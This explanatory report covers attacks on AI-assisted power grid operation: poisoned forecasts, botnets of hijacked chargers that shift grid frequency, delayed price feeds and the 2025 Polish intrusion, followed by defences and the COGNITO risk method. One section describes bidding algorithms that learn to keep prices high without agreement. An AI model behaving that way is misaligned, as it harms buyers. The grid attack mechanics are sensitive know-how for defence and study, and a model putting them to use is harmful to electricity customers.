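The size of the forecast error does not explain these differences. Microgrid 4 coped with 21 kW of unexpected load in the first stage, but the plan failed in the second stage when load was 22 kW above forecast (2,844 kW instead of 2,822). Most of the inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the network, run at a fixed output during restoration. A few others set the microgrid's voltage and frequency and must absorb any difference between forecast and actual load. After the first stage, the simulation limits how quickly these few inverters can change output, and they had too little room left to absorb the extra load.

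An error of 22 kW is 0.8 per cent of the load, about half the normal error of the Swiss forecasts. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast was accurate apart from the attack, but an ordinary forecasting error could have made the same plan fail. The 81 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of a plan without enough margin than of an unusually powerful attack. The simulation also counts the stage as failed, whereas a repair crew would probably leave one small load disconnected and continue.

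Chao and colleagues propose that the fixed-output inverters carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the flexible ones keep capacity for later surprises. They also propose that operators vary the reserve by stage. With enough spare capacity, the restoration plan can still work despite the error, whether an attacker or the weather caused it.

### Training a forecast on the cost of dispatch

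Ordinary training penalizes forecasts that are 15 MW too low and 15 MW too high equally, although the first error may lead to customers being disconnected and the second only to starting an unnecessary generator. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecasting model on the cost of the decisions based on its forecasts. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026), the forecast goes into the dispatch calculation, a redispatch calculation corrects the result, and training adjusts the forecasting model to reduce the final cost.

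Xu, Wang and Teng (2023), in *E2E-AT*, combined decision-focused learning with adversarial training. Their cost has three parts:

cost = generation + penalty for load shedding + penalty for surplus power

Load shedding carries by far the highest penalty. The software searches for the altered weather training data that raise this cost the most, regardless of their effect on forecast error. To find them, it must calculate how the final cost responds to the forecast by differentiating the mathematical conditions that every optimal dispatch satisfies.

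The test used a modified 14-node grid and 1,000 samples from a synthetic data set for Texas. Weather inputs ran from 0 to 1, and the attacks changed each one by at most 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03. The table gives the resulting cost for three training methods. Both forms of adversarial training used changes of up to 0.02.

| Training method | No attack | Attack 0.01 | Attack 0.02 | Attack 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
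| Dispatch cost, no attacks in training | 202 | 654 | 1,189 | 1,792 |
| Forecast error, with attacks in training | 397 | 677 | 978 | 1,278 |
| Dispatch cost, with attacks in training | 219 | 445 | 745 | 1,106 |

Training the forecasting model on dispatch cost, with attacks included in the training, reduced the cost under the strongest attack by 38 per cent and raised the normal cost by only 9 per cent. Adversarial training on forecast error almost doubled the normal cost and gave less protection. Some of that increase may come from training on forecast error rather than from including attacks, because the comparison has no model trained on forecast error without attacks. Even with the best method in the table, the cost under the strongest attack was more than five times the normal cost, so the method cannot replace reserve.

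It may work partly by creating reserve indirectly. Because load shedding is so expensive, a forecast trained to minimize cost is likely to overestimate demand, which makes the operator schedule more generation. An explicit reserve rule can do the same and lets staff see how large the margin is.

Wrong data about the grid did more damage than wrong weather data. Xu and colleagues also changed the susceptance of each line, a measure of how easily it carries power, by up to 15 per cent. The worst combination of changes raised the cost from 202 to 3,468, and random changes raised it to 656. Training with such errors reduced these costs to 453 and 223. An operator's line data can be inaccurate without an attack, so this training could also help in normal operation.

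On 15 samples, an exact but much slower search found more damaging weather inputs than the gradient method did, so the attack costs in the table are not a proven upper limit.

In *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026) applied the decision-focused idea to detecting intruders. They trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise attacks in two sets of grid data. False alarms and missed attacks added a penalty to the cost of particular generators, and a dispatch program then chose the cheapest plan for two or seven generators. The software retrained the classifier 100 times and kept the cheapest plan overall.

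These results are weak evidence for using the method in a control room. The method reduced cost by at most 0.20 per cent on one data set and 0.07 per cent on the other, and some settings gave no reduction. Because it keeps the lowest-cost candidate and the starting plan is one of the candidates, it can never appear to do worse than that plan. The cost also includes the artificial penalty, so reducing it may not save the operator money.

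### From test grids to control rooms

The proof about a = Hc applies to a grid of any size that uses the linear calculation and the residual test. The percentages for load shedding and cost are less general because they depend on the reserve, the generators' flexibility and the penalties in each simulation. They also measure the effects of a successful attack, not its likelihood.

Real operators have defences that the simulations leave out. They update forecasts during the day and employ staff who know what demand usually looks like. Some, such as ERCOT, also average several models. But averaging protects less if the models all use the same weather feed. In the Swiss test, input changes calculated on a substitute model also caused errors in the real one.

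An operator can learn more by repeating these tests with its own software and past data. Staff would alter the weather inputs within plausible limits, run the normal scheduling program, and record the shortage in megawatts and the remaining reserve. They could also work backwards from the grid's limits to find the smallest change in load that leaves the optimal power flow calculation without a solution, as *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) does for the linear version. Staff can compare that margin directly with their usual forecast error.

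## Remote control of many small loads

Switching thousands of chargers or heaters at the same time changes electricity demand without altering any measurement or forecast, and the grid's frequency starts to change immediately.

### How fast the frequency moves

If a platform switches on 350 MW of chargers, the spinning generators give up 350 megawatt-seconds of their kinetic energy in the first second. In a grid that stores 120,000 megawatt-seconds, that is 0.29 per cent. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so the speed falls by only half that percentage. Half of 0.29 per cent of 50 hertz is about 0.07 hertz. In general:

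rate of change of frequency = power step × 50 Hz ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

According to European grid operators' guidelines cited in *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), a blackout is hard to avoid once the frequency falls below 47.5 hertz or rises above 51.5. The table applies the formula to the company with 200,000 home chargers and shows how soon the frequency would reach those limits if it kept changing at its initial rate.

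| What the chargers do | Change in demand | Initial rate | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 active chargers stop | −350 MW | +0.07 Hz per second | 21 seconds |
| 150,000 idle chargers start | +1,050 MW | −0.22 Hz per second | 11 seconds |
| All 200,000 start from zero | +1,400 MW | −0.29 Hz per second | 9 seconds |

In practice, generator governors would begin to slow the change in frequency within seconds. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, simulated a sudden increase of 823 MW, or 1 per cent of demand, in a large North American grid. The frequency fell from 60 hertz to 59.875 in about nine seconds and then settled. Automatic load shedding in their simulation begins at 59.3 hertz, so the attack used less than a fifth of the margin.

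The margin shrinks when fewer heavy machines are running. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass, so the grid can have much less stored kinetic energy on a sunny afternoon. If it has 60,000 megawatt-seconds instead of 120,000, every rate in the table doubles.

### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated an attack on a small power grid using a botnet, a large group of hijacked internet-connected devices, made up of air conditioners and water heaters. The grid had nine nodes and 315 MW of demand. When demand suddenly rose by about 30 per cent, all the generators disconnected in less than ten seconds. An attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kW each to cause that rise.

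Their result for Poland was more alarming. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 per cent increase in demand overloaded some lines. When these disconnected, their power shifted to other lines and overloaded them too. In total, 263 lines failed and 86 per cent of demand lost supply. To raise demand that much, an attacker would need to control about 210,000 air conditioners.

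Soltan and colleagues also found that a grid is easier to disrupt while operators are restarting it after a blackout, because each restarted island has few generators and little stored energy. An attacker might instead raise demand only to make money. In one simulation, a 5 per cent rise in demand at peak hours increased generation costs by 20 per cent, which benefits the owners of reserve generators.

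A year later, Huang and colleagues simulated this kind of attack again with a more detailed model of the grid's protection equipment and found that a general blackout would be very difficult to cause. Both papers assume that the attacker controls the hijacked devices completely and can switch them all at the same moment, but they differ in how the grid responds.

| Assumption | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
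|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding at low frequency | Left out | Included |
| Overloaded line | Disconnects once its flow exceeds its rating | Disconnects after a delay that depends on the overload |
| Frequency and line flows | Separate simulations on different grids | One linked simulation |
| Largest grid | Poland, 3,120 nodes | North American region, more than 5,000 nodes |

Load shedding explains much of the difference on the small grid. When Huang and colleagues raised demand there by 15 per cent without load shedding, the frequency stayed below 58 hertz for two seconds and every generator disconnected. With load shedding, relays cut off 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz and a total of 15 per cent at 58.9 hertz. The frequency recovered, all the generators kept running, and no line remained overloaded.

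How the simulation treats overloaded lines matters more for the Polish result. An overloaded line heats up and sags, but it can often keep working for a while. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, the overload relay starts timing only when the current reaches twice the line's limit. By their formula, it then disconnects the line after 3.7 seconds at 2.2 times the limit, or 0.9 seconds at three times. The high threshold therefore protects the lines more than the delay does, and a grid with stricter relay settings could lose lines sooner. The large-scale tests used a different grid, so they don't show how far the Polish cascade would have spread with realistic relays.

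Even in the more reassuring paper, a large enough attack does serious harm. An attacker controlling more than 8 million air conditioners, about 10 per cent of demand, could split the grid into separate islands or trigger load shedding. More than 1.1 million car chargers of 7 kW would draw the same power. Load shedding spares hospitals and avoids a restart that could take days, but it still cuts off other customers.

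In both papers, the hijacked devices are spread evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) confirmed on a 39-node test grid that such attacks rarely succeed. Attacks concentrated in a few neighbouring places were considerably more successful, because distant generators cannot send enough power to the affected area and ordinary load shedding cuts demand evenly across the grid instead of where the shortage is. But the attacker has to know the current state of the grid. Of 9,139 possible combinations of three nodes, only five or six gave a reasonable chance of success, and failed attempts might alert customers or the utility. The paper also reports that a modified load-shedding scheme makes these attacks less successful.

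Choosing the right customers to disconnect is hard. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, simulated attacks that create harmful feedback between parts of a 14-node grid. Disconnecting the same load stopped one attack and made another worse. They trained a classifier to predict which disconnections would help. When it labelled a disconnection as safe, it was right 95 per cent of the time, but it found only 68 per cent of the safe choices. One wrong recommendation in twenty is a lot for software that cuts off customers. All the researchers are affiliated with the company whose simulator they used.

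An operator can also prepare for an attack by setting generators in advance so that a sudden change in demand does not overload any line, as Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2019) propose in *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks*. According to Route Fifty (2019), a US news site for state and local government, tests on a 39-node grid found that protecting against a 9 per cent increase in demand might raise costs by about 6 per cent. The operator would pay this extra cost every day, although a US national laboratory official quoted in the article considered such an attack unlikely at the time.

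### Chargers that start together without an attacker

A drop in the electricity price can cause as many car chargers to switch on at once as an attacker who has hijacked the platform controlling them. *AI Risks for Energy Networks* (Altabev and Haben, 2024), a report for the British research centre Energy Systems Catapult, describes software that charges cars at the lowest cost under tariffs that change every half hour. Each customer saves money, but many cars start charging as soon as the cheap period begins.

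Demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW if 2 per cent of chargers switched on at the same time, according to an estimate from Project REV, a British study of charging and grid resilience. The range is consistent with one 7 kW charger for each of the 12 to 26 million electric cars forecast for Britain in 2035. On a grid with 120,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, this jump would make the frequency start falling at 0.35 to 0.75 hertz per second. Europe's hourly market blocks used to cause similar steps in generation.

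Sharing the chargers among several companies does not help if they all follow the same price. Altabev and Haben describe a scenario in which a local network operator publishes its prices in advance and every aggregator moves demand into the cheapest period. This overloads the network, so the operator raises the price for that period, and the aggregators all move to another one. The scenario is hypothetical, but their report draws on interviews with 25 people from the energy sector.

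Some charging products already spread the load, which is easy because most cars need only part of the night to charge. But a company can coordinate only the cars it controls. In Britain, small aggregators do not have to join the balancing mechanism, which the national operator uses to adjust supply and demand. Together they could control as much flexible demand as a large company, but the operator would have much less contact with them.

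### When a price loop becomes unstable

If the operator sets prices according to demand while demand follows the price, the two form a feedback loop. A simple model shows when the loop settles. Let e be the difference between the current price and the price that would balance supply and demand. In each interval the operator measures the imbalance and corrects the price in proportion to it. With k as the strength of the correction:

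new e = old e − k × old e = (1 − k) × old e

If k is 1, the first correction removes the whole error. If k is 1.5, a price that is 10 euros too high becomes 5 euros too low, then 2.5 too high, and gradually settles. If k is above 2, each error is larger than the one before, so price and demand swing further each time. The loop is therefore stable when k lies between 0 and 2.

An attacker can increase k by altering prices so that customers react more strongly to every change. If k is normally 1.2, doubling the reaction raises k to 2.4 and makes the loop unstable.

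Delaying the prices can have the same effect. Suppose a share s of the price response comes from customers whose devices receive a price that is d intervals old:

new e = old e − k × [(1 − s) × old e + s × (e from d intervals earlier)]

The new error is now a weighted sum of two earlier errors, with weights 1 − k(1 − s) and −ks. If k is between 0 and 2 and s is below one half, the absolute values of these weights add up to less than 1. Each new error is then smaller than the larger of the two earlier errors, so the swings die out however long the delay is. If s is above one half, a long enough delay makes the swings grow.

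For example, suppose k is 1, the delay is two intervals, and the price has been 10 euros too high for some time. If 40 per cent of the response is delayed, the price swings to 5.6 euros too low, then 2.5 too high, then 1.1 too low. If 80 per cent is delayed, it swings to 14.4 euros too low, then 16.6 too high, then 19.9 too low.

In this model, an attacker who only delays prices has to reach the devices that provide more than half of the price response, which may belong to far fewer than half of the customers. If one aggregator's chargers provide 60 per cent of the flexible demand, delaying that company's price feed is enough. Real swings would stop growing once every flexible device was fully on or fully off, but they might overload a network before then. An attacker who reaches less than half of the response can still cause a harmful jump in demand by showing a false low price to many chargers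 at once.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked the equipment that Polish grid operators use to monitor and control wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, covers that day's attacks on at least 30 of these farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska later found that a smaller heat and power plant was also attacked the same day.

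No AI dispatch system was involved. The only sign of AI was in the program the attackers used to destroy files at the manufacturer. CERT Polska believes a language model probably wrote part of it.

| Target | What the attackers damaged or stopped | Why supply continued |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Controllers linking the farms to the grid operator, and some protection relays and operators' computers | The farms kept generating without remote control |
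| Heat and power plant with almost 500,000 customers | Data on some computers and servers | Security software stopped the file-destroying program |
| Heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents | A steam turbine and the water treatment system | Staff reset the controllers and loaded backups |

At the farms, the attackers entered through firewalls whose remote-access login was open to the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same password at several sites. Behind the firewalls, many devices still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware (the software built into a device) onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted files from other controllers.

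Some of these controllers could have checked a digital signature before accepting new firmware, but nobody had switched this feature on. Even with it on, attackers could have bypassed the check through a flaw in the software.

The farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to produce power. CERT Polska notes that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation as well. Losing all 30 farms would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at the time, so part of the protection came from the grid's spare capacity rather than computer security.

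Intruders were in the large heat plant's network months before the attack. On the day of the attack, their program began overwriting files on more than 100 computers. The security software had placed decoy files on these computers and stopped the program when it changed the decoys. A second attempt with a slightly altered program also failed.

The attack on the smaller plant shows how attackers can use one poorly protected site to reach another. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers moved from a wind farm's cellular router into the local grid operator's private mobile network, where any connected device could contact any other. There they found a controller that belonged to the heat plant, still had its factory password, and was connected to the plant's own control systems.

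To keep attacks from spreading, the grid operator had required the farm's data to pass through a simple serial link, which is harder to misuse than an ordinary network connection. But it had set no rules for the router's administration page, and the attackers reached the router through a second connection.

The attackers spent a week exploring the heat plant's network, then stopped its controllers and locked them with a password. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The plant at first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks, and it now advises companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

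It is less certain who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this group has suspected ties to Russia's security service, and that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group.

An AI dispatching these wind farms would have sent its instructions through the same routers and controllers. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have kept the attackers out, and they could have sent their own commands while the model worked correctly. A check of an AI dispatch system therefore has to cover every device between the model and the equipment it controls.

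How devices respond to a lost connection also needs testing. The Polish farms carried on as before, which was the right behaviour that day. If all 200,000 chargers in the earlier example stopped when they lost contact with the company's servers, an ordinary internet failure could remove 350 MW of demand at once. It would be safer for each charger to follow its last schedule for a while, then switch to a default schedule at a random time.

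### Limits built into devices

A random delay before each remote command takes effect makes demand change gradually instead of all at once. If each of the 150,000 idle chargers waits a random time of up to ten minutes before starting, demand rises by about 1.75 MW per second. After ten seconds it has risen by 17.5 MW instead of 1,050 MW, which the governors can easily follow. After five minutes it has risen by about 525 MW, and the next dispatch run can account for it.

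The charger itself should apply the delay, because an intruder who controls the company's servers could switch off a delay applied by the servers. For the same reason, the system that sends charging commands should not be able to replace the charger's firmware. The delay should also cover stop commands, but the charger should stop immediately if it detects an electrical fault or the driver presses the stop button, as functional safety requires.

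Delays make remote commands too slow for the fastest kinds of reserve, which aggregators would also like to sell. A charger can still respond within seconds if it measures the frequency itself and reduces its power when the frequency falls. The manufacturer then has to give different chargers different thresholds so that they do not all respond at once. Altabev and Haben explain that Germany had this problem with solar panels, because a rule required their inverters to shut down immediately at 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when there were few panels, but as their number grew, a small rise in frequency could disconnect a huge amount of generation in one step.

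Random delays do not reduce the final load, so a local transformer can still overload after ten minutes. A charger can help prevent this by lowering its power when the local voltage is too low. It can also limit itself to one start or stop in, say, 15 minutes. This would make it harder to switch demand up and down repeatedly, an attack that Huang and colleagues also considered.

The company can put a separate rate limit on its own servers. If the limit is 50 MW per minute, the AI needs 21 minutes to add 1,050 MW, which gives staff time to notice a faulty update or a strange price forecast. The limit reduces savings somewhat when a cheap period is short. It offers little protection against an intruder with full control of the servers, so it cannot replace the limits in the chargers.

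Signed commands protect the connection between the servers and the chargers. A digital signature lets a charger check that a command came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody changed it on the way. If the signed message includes the time, the charger can also reject an old price or a repeated command. But a harmful command will still have a valid signature if the AI makes a mistake or an intruder takes over the server that signs. The charger should therefore apply its own limits even to signed commands.

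After the Polish attack, CERT Polska recommended some cheaper measures for the network: blocking direct contact between devices on a private mobile network, allowing only the connections each device needs, and replacing factory passwords. If a company cannot check how someone else runs such a network, it should trust that network no more than the internet.

Splitting control among independent aggregators reduces the largest step in load that one intruder can cause. If four companies each control 50,000 of the chargers, an intruder who takes over one company can switch at most 350 MW, which would change grid frequency by 0.07 hertz per second instead of 0.29. But if the companies buy chargers from the same manufacturer or rent the same cloud service, a single flaw there would reach all 200,000 chargers. A shared price feed could also make the chargers act together without any intrusion, so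 the random delay is still necessary.

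## What AI demand management is worth and what its failure would cost

Random delays and speed limits make a charging platform safer, but they prevent it from selling its fastest services. Whether a company should accept that loss depends on how much the AI earns and how much damage it could do. The company's accounts include the earnings, but they would leave out much of the damage because it would fall on other people.

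### What moving demand saves, and for whom

Moving customers' demand to better hours has the clearest benefit of the uses of AI in electricity that RAND, a US research organisation, has modelled. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed projects in the United States, the European Union, China and Britain, then tested several applications in PyPSA, a software model of power systems. Applications on the customer's side of the meter, such as AI that shifts load, made the supply more secure. The team found no evidence that applications on the grid's side did so, although its method may have missed some benefits. Combining several applications did not necessarily improve every result.

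The two-generator grid shows where the savings come from and how a second application can cancel them. Suppose demand is 110 MW in one evening hour and 75 MW in one night hour. Generator A still supplies up to 100 MW at 30 euros per megawatt-hour, and B supplies the rest at 80 euros.

| What companies do | Evening | Night | Buyers' total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 MW at 80 euros | 75 MW at 30 euros | 11,050 euros |
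| One company moves 15 MW to the night | 95 MW at 30 euros | 90 MW at 30 euros | 5,550 euros |
| Two companies each move 15 MW to the night | 80 MW at 30 euros | 105 MW at 80 euros | 10,800 euros |

The first company halves the total bill but saves only 750 of the 5,500 euros itself. The other buyers save 4,750 euros because the evening price falls for everyone. Most of this is money that buyers would otherwise have paid generator A. If the offers reflect actual costs, producing the electricity costs only 500 euros less, because A replaces 10 MWh from B.

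When the second company makes the same sensible decision, the expensive hour moves to the night and almost all of the benefit disappears. To avoid this, each company would have needed to know the other's plan.

A simple timer could also move 15 MW to the night. AI adds value if it identifies the cheap hours better than a timer or finds more demand that customers can postpone. A company should therefore compare its AI with a timer as well as with no control.

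### When more operators adopt AI

In another RAND study, AI helped a simulated grid while few operators used it and harmed the grid when many did. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing game with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much load to serve. Their payoffs are:

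generator's payoff = −production cost − λ × size of the mismatch

aggregator's payoff = benefit from the load it serves − λ × size of the mismatch

The mismatch is the difference between production and consumption in the whole grid, including line losses and demand that never responds. The constant λ is large, so an imbalance hurts every player. The study measures the welfare of the whole grid in the same terms:

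welfare = all aggregators' benefits − all generators' costs − λ × size of the mismatch

If one operator changes its choice and the others don't, its payoff and the grid's welfare change by the same amount, so an operator that improves its own payoff also improves the grid's welfare. Problems arise from operators that sometimes choose badly.

In each round, the simulation picks one operator at random. If that operator has lost its communication link, it repeats its previous choice. Otherwise, it chooses among the available actions with these probabilities:

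probability of an action = exp(T × its payoff) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

A higher T makes an operator more likely to pick the best action. If two actions have payoffs of 1 and 0, an operator with T = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and one with T = 5 picks it 99.3 per cent of the time.

Tapia and colleagues gave the AI users four advantages, one at a time: considering every possible action while other operators considered only small changes, acting more often, losing their communication link half as often, and choosing with a higher T. For each combination of advantage and number of AI users, the team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds each. The number of AI users ranged from one generator and one aggregator to about a dozen of each.

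Problems appeared only with the wider choice of actions. With three AI users of each type, welfare quickly reached its highest level and stayed fairly stable, but with six or more of each, it fell to a much lower level in a growing number of simulations. Welfare has no real-world unit here, so its levels are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Who can consider every action | Approximate final welfare |
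|---|---|
| One generator and one aggregator | −15,000 |
| Three generators and three aggregators | −16,000 |
| Nobody, though AI users keep their other advantages | −970,000 |
| Many operators, in simulations that fell to the low level | −4,500,000 |

The low level is hard to leave. Tapia and colleagues ran the original version of the game, in which every operator can consider every action, and no simulation recovered after settling at the low level.

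A large mistake is much harder to correct than a small one. Suppose most operators can change their power by 10 MW per turn. If one makes a mistake, the next can correct it. If an AI user makes a 100 MW mistake, the others need ten correct turns to undo it, and another AI user may make a second large mistake before they finish. Sometimes the next operator cannot help at all, because a generator has only limited room to compensate for an aggregator's error.

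This result assumes that AI considers more actions without becoming less likely to choose a very bad one, which may not be true of real AI. Tapia and colleagues tested the advantages separately, so the study doesn't show whether better choices would make up for the wider range of actions. They also tested only one algorithm, and they present their conclusions as suggestions for further research. The study is a working paper without formal peer review, they could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and their model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures.

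Real grids also have a central operator that can order several power stations to correct an error together. The game is therefore more like aggregators deciding separately than like dispatch. For aggregators, its results support limiting how far an AI can change total load in one step. Tapia and colleagues recommend restricting AI's range of actions, adding human oversight or keeping AI in less critical roles. But the limit can be too tight. When nobody could make large changes, welfare was far lower than with a few unrestricted AI users. The team suggests a wider but still limited range might do better.

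### How bidding algorithms could keep prices high

An AI that bids in a market can cost buyers money without making any mistake. Suppose two companies can each supply 100 MW at a cost of 30 euros per MWh, and demand is 90 MW. If both offer at 30 euros, neither makes a profit. If both offer at 50 euros and share the sales, each earns 900 euros an hour.

Either company could lower its offer to 49 euros, sell all 90 MW and earn 1,710 euros for an hour. If its rival then offered at 30 euros, that profit would disappear. The company would gain 810 euros once and lose 900 euros for every hour the rival kept its price low. An algorithm that records the rival's reactions could learn to stay at 50 euros, although the companies never agreed on a price or exchanged a message. Buyers would then pay 4,500 euros an hour instead of the 2,700 they would pay at 30 euros.

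This example shows that two algorithms could keep prices high once they had reached high prices, but it is not evidence that real bidding software reaches them. Many competitors, changing demand, and rules that keep rivals' offers secret all make that less likely. The RAND game can't settle the question because its operators choose amounts of power, not prices.

Such behaviour would also be hard to recognise from the bids. A market monitor can estimate a gas power station's costs from the fuel price, but a battery's cost of selling now is the profit its owner gives up by not selling later, which depends on the owner's private forecast. A high offer may therefore reflect the owner's real forecast or a learned strategy. The monitor could learn more by testing the algorithm against two simulated rivals, one that reacts to lower prices and one that never does. If the algorithm undercuts only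 the rival that never reacts, it has probably learned to avoid competition. The test would not settle whether this breaks the rules on algorithmic trading.

### COGNITO, a method for choosing and scoring AI projects

Before buying an AI system, a grid company can use COGNITO to compare the system's benefits and risks. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed this five-step method with the consultancy ScottMadden. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) explain the method and cite data from many industries in which 95 per cent of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI. They attribute most failures to a poor match between the project and what the company needs or can do.

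In the first step, staff rate how well the company already performs a task. A rating of 1 means success depends on individual effort, 3 means everyone follows documented procedures, and 5 means the company continuously improves the process. Ratings of 1 or 2 call for AI projects that repair the basics, 3 for projects that make a working process more efficient, and 4 or 5 for projects that expand what already works.

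In the second step, staff choose a use of AI from a catalogue. Each entry has a readiness level and a consequence level, which describes how much harm a failure could do.

| Use of AI | Consequence level | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Demand response with customers' devices | Moderate | Ready now |
| Coordinating solar panels, batteries, car chargers and flexible loads | High | Ready now |
| Bidding in energy markets | Moderate | Emerging |
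| Autonomous control of grid protection | Highest | Future |

A charging platform fits the first two entries, so a company could choose the lower rating. Demand response is rated Moderate on the assumption that people oversee the combined load. That assumption is weak for a platform that sends more commands than people can approve, so High is the better choice.

Jones and colleagues rate market bidding as Moderate because a bad bid loses money and the company can correct it in the next trading interval. This is reasonable for bids that fail, but the rating leaves out what buyers lose if an algorithm learns to keep prices high, which is a success from its owner's point of view.

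The third step examines whether the company is ready, starting with risk. Staff score the possible consequences from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories and add up the scores. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 or more is high. The workbook form allows totals from 0 to 45, while the online version, Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, gives the scale as 1 to 45.

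Medium and high scores require a deeper analysis of which decisions remain with people, how the AI could fail, and which attacks apply. The AI can fail by being unavailable, wrong or late. If a company's chargers keep their last schedule when they lose contact, a wrong price is more dangerous than an unavailable server.

The score builds on the laboratory's 2025 white paper, in which Stewart and colleagues used almost the same nine categories. One of theirs was how well staff can still understand the system. COGNITO omits that category and counts the size and duration of an outage separately. The omission matters for a charging company, because staff who cannot explain why thousands of cars have started charging will probably take longer to stop them. The white paper also warns that people lose skills when AI takes over their tasks.

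In the last two steps, the company plans the project in detail and selects safeguards, such as manual control or a return to simple rules when the AI's output leaves its normal range. The evidence that the method works is thin. Jones and colleagues describe one anonymous utility that used the method to plan maintenance outages. Before writing any code, the utility found that its data were scattered across several systems and that its company agreements did not permit its planned ChatGPT-based approach. Finding these problems early probably saved time, but the project did not control any load.

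### Two designs for one charging platform

Suppose the company with 200,000 chargers has to choose between a slow design and a fast one. In the slow design, the AI uses only charging records, and each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes before following a command. In the fast design, chargers respond within seconds, and the AI also uses car locations and household meter data.

In business terms, the fast design is clearly better. The slow design saves 17,500 euros by shifting 350 MW for one hour, as in the first example of this company. The fast design would add 3,500 euros if the grid operator pays 10 euros per MW for each hour in which those chargers are ready to stop within seconds. It would add another 1,750 euros if the extra data help the AI find another 35 MW to shift. The total value would then rise by 30 per cent to 22,750 euros per hour.

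The change in security risk is much larger. If a false price or an intruder starts all the idle chargers, demand can rise by 1,050 MW in the first ten seconds under the fast design, 60 times the 17.5 MW possible under the slow one.

Stewart and colleagues use a list of ten attacks on machine learning published by OWASP, a software security organisation. Four of the attacks show how the fast design would change the company's risks.

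| Attack | Possible effect on the platform | What changes in the fast design |
|---|---|---|
| False input | A wrong price sends all the cars to the same hour | Cars react within seconds, and there are more data feeds to falsify |
| Poisoned training data | Altered records teach the AI wrong charging habits | There are more records to alter |
| Changed output | An intruder alters commands after the AI has calculated them | Staff have almost no time to notice |
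| Extracting information from the model | An outsider learns about customers' habits | Meter data and locations can reveal when a home is empty |

The next table scores both designs in COGNITO's nine categories. The scores are illustrative, and a real company would have to justify each one with tests and records.

| Category | Slow design (illustrative) | Fast design (illustrative) | Reason for the higher score |
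|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of supply | 2 | 4 | A sudden 1,050 MW step could trigger load shedding when few heavy machines are running |
| Duration of outage | 1 | 3 | Operators need longer to reconnect a large area |
| Safety | 1 | 3 | An outage can stop traffic lights and medical equipment |
| Damage to equipment | 1 | 2 | Repeated fast switching adds wear |
| Privacy | 2 | 4 | The company holds locations and household data |
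| Loss of critical data | 1 | 2 | More decisions depend on the same records |
| Economic cost | 2 | 3 | The company pays penalties if promised reserve fails |
| Reliability statistics | 1 | 3 | More customers lose power for longer |
| Reputation | 2 | 4 | An outage or data leak would be widely known |
| Total | 13 (low) | 28 (medium) | |

Of the 15 additional points, 8 come from the four outage categories (loss of supply, duration, safety and reliability statistics). All 8 depend on fast remote commands, which the company may not need to earn the extra 3,500 euros. If the grid operator accepts reserve from chargers that measure the frequency themselves, the company can keep the random delay for remote commands and most of the additional income. It could also ask drivers when they need their cars instead of collecting their locations and meter data, which would cost it at most 1,750 euros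 an hour.

### What the total can hide

COGNITO is more useful for comparing two designs than for deciding whether either is safe. If the same staff score both designs, their habits affect both totals in a similar way, and the categories show where the difference comes from. A single total is much less reliable, because if another team scored just three categories one point higher, the fast design would reach 31 and be rated high risk.

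Adding the scores can also hide a disaster. An AI that could kill someone but had no other harmful effect would score 5 for safety and 0 for everything else. Its total of 5 would count as low risk, so the company would not have to do the deeper analysis. The catalogue's separate consequence level gives some protection against this. A rule requiring the deeper analysis whenever safety or loss of supply scores 4 or 5, whatever the total, would give more.

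Outages count several times because loss of supply, duration and reliability statistics all describe the same event. Together, these measures account for 10 of the fast design's 28 points.

The nine-category form has no column for likelihood either. A stronger login makes an intrusion less likely, but it doesn't change what an intruder could do, so the score stays the same. The company therefore cannot use the total to decide whether a security measure is worth its price.

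The result also depends on how much of the system the assessment covers. If four companies each ran some of the chargers, each would assess only its own step in load and might reach a low score. None would assess a false price that moved all the chargers together. In the RAND game, an individual operator would likewise miss the harm, because it appears only when many operators use AI.

### Costs outside the company's accounts

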